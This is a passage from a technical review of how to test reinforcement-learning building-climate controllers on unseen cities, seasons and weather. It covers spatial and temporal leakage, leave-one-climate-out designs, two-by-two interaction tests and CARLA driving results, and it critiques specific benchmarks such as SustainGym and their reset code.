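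Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, tried both methods on forests in central Africa. Their model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in forest biomass when the test plots were chosen at random, but almost none when they were spatially separated from the training plots. The random test greatly overstated how well the model could map forest far from the existing plots.

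Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object that the blocks can make a test too hard. If the plots already cover the mapped region, most points on the map are near a plot. Leaving out a whole block then makes the model predict at distances from the training plots that it would rarely face in use, so the score is too pessimistic. They prefer to test on a random sample of sites from the region.

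The disagreement is largely about where people will use the map, and the same reasoning applies to a controller. The designer can calculate the distance from each planned installation site to the nearest training climate, and the test climates should have a similar distribution of distances. For a controller trained in Tucson, a New York test is too pessimistic if the controller is meant for nearby desert towns, about right if it is meant for the north-eastern United States, and too easy if the supplier also plans to sell it in Stockholm.

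These distances are in degrees Celsius, and distance in kilometres can be a poor substitute. Seattle and Port Angeles are only about 100 km apart but differ by 2.0 °C in the monthly figures. Tucson and Tampa are closer by this measure, at 1.7 °C, despite being more than 2,500 km apart.

The comparison with ecology is limited because a map model gets no feedback on its predictions, whereas a controller reads the indoor temperature every few minutes and can correct its mistakes. Its performance may therefore fall more slowly with distance than a map's accuracy does. Ecologists also have to work with the plots they have, while a simulator can run any city that has a weather file, so a designer can test at several distances and graph the score against distance. Qu and colleagues' cities leave a gap between 5.1 and 10.5 °C, which two cities on SustainGym's list, San Diego (6.7 °C) and Albuquerque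 (8.3 °C), would help to fill.

Combining the scores from different test cities hides how an agent performed in each one. Al Sayed, Boodi and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy vs. Off-Policy HVAC Control*, trained two agents on a full year of weather to control the HVAC system of a university amphitheatre in Luxembourg. They tested the agents in San Diego, which is warm for most of the year, and Brest, a mild and rainy port in north-western France. One agent used PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, and the other used SAC–Gumbel, which also reuses older experience. Across the two cities, SAC–Gumbel had 30% fewer comfort violations than PPO in occupied hours but used 83% more energy.

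The combined figures do not show whether the extra energy went into heating in Brest or cooling in San Diego. They also compare the two agents only with each other, so they cannot show how much either agent's performance dropped outside Luxembourg.

### One direction or both

When an agent trained in city A scores well in city B, B may simply be easy. To allow for this, the designer can train a second agent in B and calculate how far the first falls short of it there:

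loss(A → B) = J(π_B, B) − J(π_A, B)

where π_A and π_B are the policies trained in A and B. Once both agents exist, the opposite transfer needs no further training. Yu and colleagues' five agents provide 20 transfers between different cities in this way.

*ADAPT* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in both directions between Stockholm and Arizona. Sinergym gives mean temperatures of 6.4 °C for its Stockholm file and 21.7 °C for its Arizona file. The Wasserstein distance between two temperature distributions is at least the difference in their means, so by that measure these climates are at least 15 °C apart.

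Yang and colleagues' system first learns a model that predicts how indoor conditions will change if the control settings stay the same. During training, a penalty pushes the predictions towards obeying a heat-balance equation, whose coefficients the system learns from data. A reinforcement-learning controller then uses the predictions to choose actions. Yang and colleagues compared several prediction models using the same type of controller. In both directions, the version with the heat-balance penalty saved more energy and kept the temperature closer to the permitted range than the purely data-driven models.

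Two features of the design limit what the test shows about other buildings. The simulated building is a windowless data centre whose servers produce heat all year, so its controller has to remove heat in either climate. An office controller moved from Arizona to Stockholm would have to switch from cooling to heating for much of the year. The system also trains in two stages, with the prediction model frozen while the controller learns. If the controller learns in the new climate, the test shows only that the prediction model transfers, which is a weaker result than the transfer of a frozen policy. Reports of such tests should state where each part was trained.

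### Leave-one-climate-out or a fixed split

A fixed split assigns each climate to training or testing once. Leave-one-climate-out rotates the roles. With K climates, the designer trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every climate has served as the test:

score = (1/K) Σ_k J(π_−k, k)

where π_−k is a policy trained without climate k. The result no longer depends on one choice of test city, and the designer gets K scores to compare.

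Holding out each city in turn takes many more training runs. Qu and colleagues' design takes 60, and rotating through their six cities would take 360. The six scores for a method would also not be fully independent, because any two of the training sets share four of their five cities. Each round also needs its own validation climate for tuning, chosen from the training climates.

The average can also mix interpolation with extrapolation. The other five cities cover all of Tampa's monthly temperatures, but none has a month as cold as New York's January or February. Each city's score should therefore be reported alongside the average. A fixed split makes more sense when it is known where the controller will be used, or when several research groups want to compare methods on the same untouched test set.

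In either design, the split has to hold out whatever the claim is about. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,000 environments, with 1,000 versions of each of six building types. The commercial buildings cover 16 locations in North America, and the houses represent the housing stock of Québec. That many locations could support a thorough test on unseen climates, but the split supplied with the suite does not provide one, because it puts 90% of the buildings at each location in training and 10% in testing.

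If the locations have equal shares, each has about 62 versions of a given commercial building, with 56 in training and 6 in testing. For each of those six, the training set contains dozens of similar buildings in the same climate, so the split holds out buildings but not climates. Taboga and colleagues' experiment on changed building dynamics uses only houses, all from one climate zone, during 90 days of winter. The policies trained on many houses controlled the temperature well in most of the 100 unseen houses but failed in a few. This is useful evidence about moving policies between buildings, but the experiment didn't test moving them between climates.

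A researcher could make a climate test from the same collection by training on 15 of its 16 locations and testing on the other. However, the locations fall into eight climate zones, so the training set will often include another location from the same zone as the one left out. Leaving out a whole zone at a time would make a harder test, much like the ecologists' blocks.

### What else changes with the city

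Real buildings in New York and Tucson differ in more than weather. When a simulator switches cities, it may change some of these other features and leave others fixed, and either choice affects the result.

Insulation is one example, because building codes usually require more of it in cold places. SustainGym uses the same building in every city, which isolates the effect of the weather but probably makes heating harder than in a typical New York building. Taboga and colleagues instead tie insulation to the climate zone. For instance, they sample the heat loss of windows from 0.8 to 1.3 times the maximum that the American engineering standard ASHRAE 90.1 allows in that zone. Their buildings are more realistic, but a drop in score between zones could come from the weather or from the building. To separate the two effects, a designer can first run the old building in the new weather and then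 change the building.

In SustainGym's code, ground temperature has a sizable effect on heat loss. The imaginary small-office room from the first section exchanges about 16 watts with the ground for each degree Celsius of difference, about half as much as it exchanges through its walls and window. From January to July, New York's listed ground temperature averages 10.3 °C below Tucson's, which adds about 165 watts of heat loss.

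Changing the weather file in EnergyPlus may not change the ground temperatures. Big Ladder Software's *Group*, a page of EnergyPlus documentation, explains that the location in the weather file overrides the one in the building model. But according to Climate.OneBuilding's *EnergyPlus Weather File Format*, one common option takes ground temperatures from the weather file only if the building model does not contain its own. The standard American prototype buildings contain their own, so a tester who loads New York weather into the Tucson prototype and changes nothing else can end up simulating New York weather with Tucson ground temperatures.

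Engineers also choose equipment to suit the local extremes. RESNET's *Design Temperature Limits by State and County, and U.S. Territory* (2019) lists separate limits for each American county, such as 96 °F (36 °C) for cooling and 24 °F (−4 °C) for heating in Autauga County, Alabama. A heating system chosen for Tucson might be too small for a New York January, and no policy could make up for that. SustainGym gives every zone 8,000 watts by default in every city, while the imaginary room needed less than 700 watts in freezing weather. Equipment that large would never reach full power, so the test could not reveal this problem.

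If the reward includes electricity cost, an agent may score poorly in a new city because of the city's prices rather than its weather. For example, cooling a building before dawn can save money where power is cheap at night, but an agent trained on a flat price has no reason to learn this. Qu and colleagues avoid the problem because their reward contains no prices. Other designers can use the same tariff in every city or report energy and comfort separately.

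The baseline may also be weaker in some places than in others. Yu and colleagues found that their agents improved on the default settings most in Singapore and least in London, and they concluded that hot cities generally benefit more. But the default cooling threshold in both cities was 380 kelvin, or 107 °C, so the air conditioning never came on. That makes little difference in London for most of the year, but in Singapore the agent was compared with a tropical building that had no cooling. The weather data also differed, with station observations for London and reanalysis for the other four cities.

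Differences in how observations are scaled are easier to miss. SustainGym divides the sunshine in each weather file by the highest value in that file, so a reading of 0.5 means half of that city's strongest sunshine and can stand for different amounts of heat in Tucson and New York. A designer can avoid this by setting the scale from the training data and using it everywhere.

### Port Angeles under Seattle's name

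Qu and colleagues' Seattle test may combine Port Angeles weather with Seattle ground temperatures. This can happen because SustainGym takes the weather type and the location name as separate arguments and doesn't check that they agree. The weather type for Seattle's own airport is "Mixed_Marine", not "Cool_Marine".

According to the monthly figures, Port Angeles air is about 2 °C colder than Seattle air from January to July. If the test did use this mixture, that difference would add about 63 watts to the imaginary room's heat loss and widen the test's temperature gap with Tucson from 11.2 to 13.2 °C. Comparisons between methods would still be fair, since they all faced the same weather, but the scores would reflect performance in Port Angeles rather than Seattle.

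A misspelt location could do more damage. If the name is not in SustainGym's list and the user supplies no ground temperatures, the code sets the ground to 0 °C all year without a warning. Two of the cities are spelt "NewYork" and "ElPaso" in the list but appear with spaces in Qu and colleagues' table. We can't tell from the table what they typed into the code. For New York, the error would make the ground 6 °C too cold on average from January to July and add almost 100 watts of heat loss in the imaginary room.

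The list needs checking for very cold cities. For Fairbanks, Alaska, it gives ground temperatures of 17.7, 19.3, 17.6 and 15.4 °C for February to May, then 0.7 °C for July. These values fit a delayed Alaskan winter only if the first four are negative, so those four have probably lost their minus signs. Rochester and International Falls in Minnesota show the same pattern. An extreme-climate test that used the Fairbanks values would put warm ground under the building in the middle of the cold season.

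Recording the building and the weather separately makes such mistakes easier to find. One dataset of simulated buildings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning data, has separate columns for the building's climate zone and the weather file's climate zone. A controller test can record both, along with the exact name of the weather file and the ground temperatures the simulator used.

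## Splitting by time

A split by time uses the same building and city for training and testing, but different dates. It suits an owner who has trained a controller on part of a year and wants to know how well it will work in the rest of that year or in the next one. The test designer can hold out single days, blocks of days, whole seasons or whole years.

| Held out | What a good score supports | Main weakness |
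|---|---|---|
| Days picked at random | The policy copes with other days from a period it already knows | Nearly every test day has a training day beside it |
| Blocks of a week or more | It copes with new spells of weather in a familiar season | Gaps between blocks use up data |
| A whole season | It copes with conditions outside its training range | The "new" season may resemble one in training |
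| Whole years | It copes with other years in the same place | The designer needs several years of recorded weather |

### Why random days leak

A warm day is usually followed by another warm day, because the same air is still overhead. This persistence can be measured by the correlation, r, between one day's departure from the normal temperature for the date and the next day's. In the simplest model of persistence, days that are k days apart have a correlation of r^k. If r is 0.7, the correlation falls to 0.34 for days three apart and 0.08 for days a week apart.

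If we shuffle the days of a year and put four in five into training, a test day has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having a training day immediately before or after it. Most of the test weather is then nearly the same as weather the agent has trained on. This is called temporal leakage. It is the same fault as in the ecologists' randomly chosen plots, except that the test data are too close to the training data in time rather than in space.

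Leakage probably inflates a controller's score less than a forecasting model's, since the controller still has to act well on the day. But a policy that had memorised good responses to particular training days would also do well on the days next to them. If the score falls even on randomly chosen held-out days, the agent has overfitted badly, but a score that doesn't fall is much weaker evidence that the agent hasn't overfitted.

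Training and test episodes can also contain some of the same hours of weather. When a user resets SustainGym's building task without a seed, the episode starts at any five-minute step of the year, so two one-day episodes can share 23 hours of weather. After 600 training episodes started this way, a new random episode would overlap about three of them on average, and the chance that it overlaps none is under 4%. Sorting episodes into training and test sets after drawing them therefore does little to separate the weather. The designer has to split the dates before drawing any episodes.

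### Blocks and gaps

Holding out blocks of consecutive days removes most of the leakage, because only the days near the edges of a block have training days close by. Six days lie within three days of an edge in a 30-day block, as do six of the seven days in a one-week block. Short blocks therefore need a gap of a few days on each side that the designer uses for neither training nor testing.

When the correlation r between one day's weather and the next is 0.7, a six-day gap reduces the correlation across the boundary to 0.08. Where weather persists longer and r is 0.85, the same gap leaves a correlation of 0.32, and reducing it to 0.10 takes 13 days. The designer can estimate r from a local record after removing the normal seasonal cycle, which would otherwise make days weeks apart look correlated.

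The more test blocks there are, the more days are lost to gaps. Twelve test weeks, one in each month, with a six-day gap on each side, leave only 137 days of the year for training. Three four-week blocks provide the same 84 test days and leave 245 for training, but they leave long stretches of the year untested. If the test should cover every season, using several years of weather is better than shortening the gaps.

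A gap between the training and test periods also helps when the simulation runs continuously from one day to the next, because it gives heavy walls time to lose heat stored during the training period. SustainGym does not need a gap for this reason, since every episode starts with all zones at the target temperature.

A typical-year file already has breaks where it joins months from different years, and a boundary placed at such a join needs little or no gap. The source years are worth checking first, because adjacent months can come from the same year. In one typical-year file for the Tucson air base, *USA_AZ_Tucson-Davis-Monthan.AFB.722745_TMYx.zip*, January comes from 1942 and February from 2003, but August and September both come from 1969, so there is no break between them. (SustainGym uses an older file for the same base, with its own source years.) Qu and colleagues end their training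 period on day 200, 19 July, in the middle of a month, so days 200 and 201 are consecutive days of the same real July.

Splitting the data into blocks would also allow a test on Tucson days held out of training, which Qu and colleagues' design lacks. Holding out one week from each month between January and July would be enough.

### When spring stands in for autumn

Holding out a whole season makes the test harder only if the training period contains nothing like it. Days 1 to 200 run from January to mid-July and include winter, spring and the hottest part of the Tucson summer, so the rest of the year adds few new temperatures. The figures below, converted from Climate Charts' *Tucson Wfo, Arizona*, pair each later month with the most similar month in the first half of the year.

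| Later month | Average high / low (°C) | Most similar earlier month | Average high / low (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 36.1 / 23.7 | July | 37.2 / 24.3 |
| September | 34.5 / 21.4 | June | 37.3 / 22.1 |
| October | 29.0 / 15.1 | April | 27.5 / 12.6 |
| November | 22.8 / 8.9 | March | 23.3 / 9.1 |
| December | 18.0 / 4.9 | January | 18.3 / 5.3 |

March and November have nearly the same number of heating degree days, 87 and 91 with a base of 65 °F (18.3 °C). An agent trained on January to July and tested on August to December is interpolating in air temperature.

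Days with the same air temperature can differ in other inputs. The sun takes the same path on 15 November as in late January, so a November day is shorter than a March day of the same temperature. Ground temperature makes a bigger difference in SustainGym, where it lags air temperature by about three months. In Tucson, the ground is at 11.9 °C in March and 29.8 °C in November.

In the imaginary small-office room from the first section, the walls and window lose about 185 watts when the outdoor air is at 16 °C, the approximate mean for both months. The room also loses about 160 watts to the ground in March, but gains about 125 watts from it in November. If heat from the sun and occupants is ignored, the equipment has to add about 345 watts in March and only 60 in November.

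The agent also observes the ground temperature. In Tucson, this never exceeds 23.3 °C from January to July and never falls below 26.3 °C from August to December. A test on the second half of the year would pair air temperatures similar to those in training with ground temperatures outside the training range. Real ground temperatures also lag behind the air, though usually with a smaller swing. If a policy did badly in this test, the cause could as easily be the simulator's table of ground temperatures as the change of season.

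### Calendar inputs

Many controllers receive the date as well as the weather, because the date helps them anticipate seasonal patterns. In an unseen season, the date input fails for reasons unrelated to heating or cooling.

If the input is the day of the year divided by 365, training on days 1 to 200 covers values up to 0.55, and every later day has a higher value than any seen in training. Giving each month its own on–off input is worse. The August input is zero throughout training, and the usual learning rule changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the August weights keep their random initial values. On 1 August the input switches to one, which adds those random values to the network's calculations.

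Designers often replace the day number d with the pair sin(2πd/365) and cos(2πd/365), which joins 31 December smoothly to 1 January, but this doesn't solve the problem either. The cosine is the same in mid-March and mid-October, so only the sine distinguishes them. Over days 1 to 200 the sine stays above about −0.3, but in mid-October it is close to −1.

The simplest remedy is to leave the date out of the agent's inputs in a season test and keep the hour and the day of the week, which occur in every season. Qu and colleagues' agents receive no calendar input. However, SustainGym's ground temperature could substitute for the date, since it has a different value in most months.

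If a policy needs the date, the tester can run it again in the held-out season with the date fixed at a value from training. If the score changes a lot, the result depends on the calendar input as well as the weather. In a split by whole years, the day of the year is a safe input because every date occurs in training, but the year number is still unsafe.

### What season tests have found

In SustainGym's own season test, agents trained in winter did much better in winter than agents trained in summer. Yeh and colleagues ran it with three standard learning methods in a small Tucson office, and labelled the two periods June 2004 and January 2003. (One sentence of their appendix makes summer the test season, but the next sentence and the main table both say winter.)

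SustainGym's Tucson weather comes from a single TMY3 file, so the labels 2003 and 2004 almost certainly refer to the years that supplied the typical January and the typical June. The test therefore contains only one example of each month and no information about how one winter differs from another. The change of season is also extreme. By the Climate Charts figures, Tucson's average low in June is 22.1 °C, well above its average high in January, 18.3 °C, so the two months have few temperatures in common. The result is convincing evidence that training in June alone does not prepare an agent for January. A milder change of season might reduce performance much less, and Yeh and colleagues did not test training in January and running the agent in June.

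In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues (2025) studied two agents in Google's simulator of a real office building, using recorded outdoor temperatures. They trained the agents on the fortnight from 6 July and tested them on four later fortnights, starting on the 6th of August, September, October and November. They avoided adjacent weeks because the weather in them could be highly correlated, and their first test begins 17 days after training ends.

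Both agents beat the building's ordinary schedule in all four fortnights. Every controller's return fell from August to November, including that of the schedule, which doesn't learn and so cannot have overfitted. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing need for heating. That is plausible, but without an agent trained in November, we can't tell how much of the agents' decline came from harder weather and how much from unfamiliarity.

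The schedule may have been easy to beat. In a second experiment, Goldfeder and colleagues ran one agent through each test fortnight, averaged its actions over each week and replayed the averages. Even this plan beat the schedule, and they concluded that the schedule was inefficient. An agent could therefore have beaten the schedule in November with sensible average settings, even if it responded poorly to hourly changes in the weather.

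Before training, they filled the agents' memory with 6,720 steps of the ordinary schedule, which they describe as seven days. At 15 minutes a step it is 70 days, and 70 consecutive days from 6 July would run through the August test and into the September one. The steps probably came from five passes through the training fortnight, which also total exactly 6,720 and would not overlap either test. In any time split, a designer should check which dates such data covers.

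Yang and colleagues tested the swap in both directions in a simulator that they calibrated to a seven-zone office in Hebei, China. Most of their published figures concern the prediction model rather than the controller. The table gives the error in predicted room temperature as a percentage of the mean.

| Prediction model | Summer to winter | Winter to summer |
|---|---|---|
| With the heat-balance penalty | 11.6 | 6.8 |
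| Same model without the penalty | 16.1 | 9.6 |
| MambaFormer, a purely data-driven model | 43.2 | 34.0 |
| VAE, another data-driven model | 45.0 | 38.2 |

The models rank the same in both directions, but which direction is harder depends on what they have to predict. Room temperature was harder to predict when moving from summer to winter, while occupancy was harder when moving from winter to summer. The best model's occupancy predictions were exactly right 98% of the time in winter and 77% in summer. When Yang and colleagues connected the models to identical controllers, the model with the penalty also gave the best balance of energy, comfort and smooth operation in the winter-to-summer swap.

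The winter-to-summer swap is not a clean test, however, because Yang and colleagues used it to set the strength of the penalty. They tried five values on that swap, then used the best one throughout. The room-temperature error was 6.8% at the chosen strength and 9.3% at the highest strength, which was barely better than no penalty. Summer was therefore a validation season, just as Tampa and Honolulu were validation climates for Qu and colleagues. The summer-to-winter result is cleaner, although winter data was used for training during the tuning.

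Controllers can also fail to generalise within a single season. *From Model-Based to Model-Free* (Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared seven ways of controlling a building's cooling, using simulations of summer only. The building was under demand-response schemes, in which the price of electricity changes with the time of day or the state of the grid. Hybrid controllers, which combine learning with a model of the building, were accurate when the test stayed within the distribution of the training data. Outside it, these and the other data-driven controllers could fail to generalise.

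A few hot days can matter so much because, in their equations, the chiller's power is proportional to the airflow multiplied by the difference between the outdoor and supply air temperatures, and most of the fan's power grows with the cube of the airflow. With supply air at 13 °C, if the outdoor temperature rises from 30 to 38 °C and the building needs 20% more air, chiller power rises by 76% and the variable part of the fan's power by 73%. A high afternoon electricity price raises the cost further. Two neighbouring blocks of the same summer can therefore have similar average temperatures but very different costs if only one contains the heatwave, so the designer should compare their hottest days as well as their means.

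### Whole years

An owner usually wants to know how the agent will perform next year, and the closest test is to run it on a recorded year held out of training. That year includes every season, so the calendar inputs work. A single typical-year file cannot support this test. *users manual tmy2s*, the guide to an earlier edition of these files, warns that a typical year is not necessarily a good indicator of the next year, or even the next five.

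Sinergym accepts a list of weather files, so a designer can list one file for each training year and hold out the other years. If the held-out years alternate with the training years, both sets have much the same climate, which suits a comparison of methods. Holding out the most recent years is closer to actual use, because the climate may have warmed since the training years, but a drop in score then combines the effect of any warming with the effect of unfamiliar years.

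For a study of heating in the northern hemisphere, a year that runs from July to June can be a better unit than the calendar year because it keeps each winter whole. A split at 1 January can put half of an unusually cold winter in the training data and the other half in the test data.

In crop management, the year is the natural unit for splitting data because an episode lasts a growing season. An agent that schedules irrigation or fertiliser gets one harvest per field per year, and all the fields in a district share the same drought. Shuffling fields or days would put that drought in both the training and test sets, so only a split by years shows how the agent handles a dry year that was not in its training data. A building-control agent gets 365 one-day episodes from a year, which makes its data look more plentiful, but those episodes still cover only one summer.

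### Which days are days 400 to 600?

Qu and colleagues run both of their season tests on days 400 to 600 of a 365-day weather file, but they do not explain how those day numbers map to dates.

The first is that the count wraps round, so that day 366 is 1 January again and days 400 to 600 become days 35 to 235, or 4 February to 23 August. Of those 201 days, 166 are in the training range, and the 35 new ones run from 20 July to 23 August. Fifty random test episodes would include about nine new days, all in high summer.

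The other follows from SustainGym's public reset code. In most simulators a seed is an arbitrary number that makes random choices repeatable, but here it sets the date. The code calculates

start = min(⌊(seed/365) × N⌋, N − 1)

where N is the number of five-minute steps in the file and the brackets mean rounding down. Seed 0 starts on 1 January, and SustainGym's own example, seed 123, starts shortly before midnight on 3 May. Any seed of 365 or more hits the limit and starts at the very last step of the file. After that one step the simulator returns to the beginning and spends the rest of the episode on 1 January.

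If Qu and colleagues passed their day numbers to this code as seeds, all 50 test episodes were therefore the same day.

| Reading of "days 400 to 600" | Weather in the test | Days outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| The count wraps round after day 365 | 4 February to 23 August | 35 of 201 |
| The numbers are seeds for the public reset code | 1 January, 50 times | At most one |

The "at most one" is needed because seeds count from zero. If training used seeds 1 to 200, it began at the end of 1 January and missed nearly all of that day. The test day would then be new but still next to the first training day.

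Neither possibility is certain. Qu and colleagues may have changed the reset code or supplied longer weather data. The public repository is only weak evidence of the code they ran. Yeh and colleagues last updated it in September 2025, five months before Qu and colleagues' paper appeared, so the experiments may have used an earlier version.

The published scores do not settle the matter either. In the Tucson season test, the robust version based on total variation scored 0.898 with VDN (against 0.877 for the ordinary version), 0.916 with QMIX (against 0.895) and 0.861 with QTRAN (against 0.816). The margins of error reported with these scores come from the spread between five training runs. Those runs produce five different policies, whose scores would differ whether they were tested on one day or fifty, so the margins would look normal either way.

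All the methods faced the same test weather, so the comparison between them is fair. But if either reading is right, the scores are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in a new season. The Tucson test would consist mostly of either familiar days or a single winter day, and the New York test would measure a change of city with almost no change of season. Even a correct test on days 201 to 365 would have included mostly familiar air temperatures, as explained above. In Tucson, training on May to September and testing on December to February would give a much clearer change of season.

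The same reset code, when called without a seed, also draws the start day from the whole year, including the held-out days. Training programs commonly seed only the first reset. If that happened with a training period of days 1 to 200, about 45% of the later episodes would start on days the designer meant to hold out.

### Checks before and after the run

The most useful precaution is to record the date and outdoor temperature at every step, in both training and testing. Some simulators make this easy. An early version of Sinergym's *Environments* page lists the year, month, day and hour among the values returned at each step. The same page includes a demonstration task that runs only from 1 January to 31 March. Anyone who trained on it thinking it covered a full year would see the mistake in the logged dates.

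The tester can count the distinct test days in that record. Fifty random draws from the 165 days between 20 July and 31 December should give about 43 different days, because a few will repeat. A count of one or two reveals the fault in the reset code. The tester can also compare the test dates with the training dates. The two sets should not overlap, so any shared date reveals the wrap-round fault.

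Plotting each input against date, including outdoor and ground temperature, with training and testing in different colours, can reveal errors that nobody thought to check for. A wrapped test period appears on top of the training period, and a repeated day appears as a single short line. The graphs also show whether the held-out season covers new temperatures or only new dates.

The returns can reveal a fault in the test. A frozen policy that always takes its highest-valued action should earn different returns on different days. If all fifty returns match to the last decimal place, every episode almost certainly used the same weather. An average would not show this, so the tester should save the return of every episode.

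Removing the held-out days from the training simulator altogether is safer still. In SustainGym, the designer can shorten the weather series before creating the environment, so that an unseeded reset cannot draw a held-out day. The designer then needs to recalculate the seeds, because the code still divides by 365. With a 200-day series, for example, seed 100 would start on day 55.

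## Changing place, season and weather type together

A supplier who trains a controller on spring weather in Tucson and installs it in New York in autumn changes the place and the season at once. Real data often shift this way. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives the example of satellite images, which differ by region and date. A test that changes both place and season is therefore realistic, but if the score falls, the test cannot show which change caused the drop.

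### The two-by-two design

To separate the two changes, the tester scores the same policy in four cells:

| | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Old place | Y00 | Y01 |
| New place | Y10 | Y11 |

A combined test gives only Y11, which the tester usually compares with Y00. That comparison cannot distinguish between the three hypothetical policies below.

| Policy | Y00 | Y10 (new place) | Y01 (new period) | Y11 (both) | Interaction |
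|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

Policy A fails because of the place, while B loses something to each change. Policy C copes with either change alone and fails only when they occur together. The last column comes from

interaction = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

The interaction is the effect of the new place in the new period, Y11 − Y01, minus its effect in the old period, Y10 − Y00. If it is zero, the effects of the two changes add up. If it is negative, the changes together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is positive, they do less.

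An interaction can come from the weather rather than the agent, because the effects of place and season on weather are not additive. In the approximate monthly figures used earlier for January to July, the warmest month is 18.5 °C warmer than the coldest in Tucson and 25.2 °C warmer in New York. Changing the season therefore changes the temperature more in New York, so even a very good controller might show an interaction. Running a simple fixed controller through the same four cells gives some idea of how much of the interaction comes from the weather.

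Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 0.04, the interaction has a standard error of 0.08. Testing the same trained policies in every cell usually helps, because a poor policy tends to score lower in all four. The tester can then calculate the interaction for each training run and average the results.

### Tucson and New York

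The three experiments by Qu and colleagues fill all four cells of a two-by-two design for Tucson and New York, although they did not present their work that way. The climate experiment gives Y00 and Y10, the season experiment gives Y01, and the combined experiment gives Y11. The table shows the scores they report for the season test in Tucson, then for the combined test in New York.

| Training method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
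|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 → 0.440 | 0.895 → 0.478 | 0.816 → 0.654 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 → 0.624 | 0.499 → 0.383 | 0.508 → 0.520 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.898 → 0.627 | 0.916 → 0.520 | 0.861 → 0.733 |
| Robust, ρ-contamination | 0.869 → 0.551 | 0.911 → 0.500 | 0.825 → 0.682 |

The ordinary agents score 0.82 to 0.90 on the season test and 0.44 to 0.65 on the combined test. For VDN, the average penalty per step rises from about 3.8 on the season test to 17.5 on the combined test. Both tests use days "400 to 600", so the difference in score is the effect of the city, whatever dates those days refer to. Changing the city lowers the score by 0.437 for VDN, 0.417 for QMIX and 0.162 for QTRAN.

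These numbers also give an upper limit on the harm done by the change of period in Tucson. No score can exceed 1, so the ordinary VDN agents can have lost at most 0.123 when the period changed, and QMIX at most 0.105. Both then lost more than 0.4 in the move to New York. For QTRAN the limit is 0.184, slightly more than the 0.162 it lost in the move, so its reported scores do not show which change mattered more.

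This reasoning changes the period first and the city second. In the other order the split could look different, because the period might matter little in Tucson and a lot in New York. Deciding that requires Y00 and Y10, which Qu and colleagues show only as bars in a graph. For ordinary VDN,

interaction = (Y00 − Y10) − 0.437

If the New York bar is less than 0.437 below the Tucson bar, the two changes compound each other, and if it is further below, they partly offset each other. Values read from the graph are approximate, and an error of 0.02 in each bar could shift the interaction by 0.04, on top of the variation between training runs.

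The two printed tests would lead a buyer to different choices. Among the ordinary agents, QMIX does best and QTRAN worst on the season test, but QTRAN does best by a wide margin in New York. The robust version based on total variation also gains more over its ordinary counterpart in New York than in Tucson: 0.187 against 0.021 for VDN, 0.042 against 0.021 for QMIX and 0.079 against 0.045 for QTRAN. (Whether gains of this size exceed the noise is a separate question, which depends on the number of training runs.)

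A method can be little affected by place and still perform poorly. GroupDR with VDN scores 0.624 in both cities, but in Tucson that is 0.25 below the ordinary agents.

### Weather types in a driving simulator

Tests on buildings describe weather with numbers such as temperature, whereas driving tests usually treat it as a category, such as clear noon or rain at sunset. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source driving simulator of the same name and used it in a full two-by-two test of town and weather. The simulator's weather settings control the sun's position and colour, cloud, fog, rain and puddles on the road. Town 1 was for training and Town 2 for testing. The training weathers were clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and daytime after rain, and the test weathers were cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset.

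They compared three systems. One was a modular pipeline, with trained networks to interpret the camera image and hand-written rules to drive. The second learned to imitate human drivers, and the third used reinforcement learning, with 10 million steps of practice, equivalent to about 12 days of driving. An episode counted as a success if the car reached its goal within a time limit. The reinforcement-learning agent's success rates, in per cent, were:

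| Task | Training conditions | New town | New weather | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 89 | 74 | 86 | 68 | −3 |
| One turn | 34 | 12 | 16 | 20 | +26 |
| Full route | 14 | 3 | 2 | 6 | +15 |
| Full route with traffic | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | +7 |

The interactions on the one-turn task and both full-route tasks had to be positive because a success rate can't fall below zero, so they aren't evidence that the two changes partly cancelled out. On the one-turn task, success fell by 22 points in the new town and by 18 in the new weather, and subtracting both losses gives a predicted success rate of −6%. The prediction is also negative for both full-route tasks. Only on the straight road is the predicted rate high enough for the interaction to mean much, and there the interaction is close to zero.

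Dosovitskiy and colleagues report running 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and weather set. Success rates over 25 episodes must be multiples of 4%, but many of the published percentages are not. The figures for the two learned agents would all fit 25 episodes in each individual weather, or 100 across the training weathers and 50 across the test weathers. Even with 50 episodes, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the rates of 12%, 16% and 20% on the one-turn task may not reflect a real difference.

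The modular pipeline's results are the best argument for running the combined cell. On the straight road, it succeeded in 98% of episodes in training conditions, 92% in the new town and 100% in the new weather. From those three results, one would expect about 94% with both changes together, but it achieved only 50%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that its vision system failed systematically when complex weather was combined with unfamiliar surroundings. But on the full route without traffic, the new weather raised its success in the new town from 24% to 47%, so even the sign of the interaction depended on the task.

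New weather alone did little harm to the pipeline and the imitation agent, while a new town at least halved their success on the full routes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training, which covered four weathers but only one town. The test weathers were also fairly mild changes, because the agents had already seen both rain and sunset, though not together. The full routes averaged 770 metres in the training town (Town 1) and 360 in the new one (Town 2), so the loss could have been larger on routes of equal length.

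### Later driving tests

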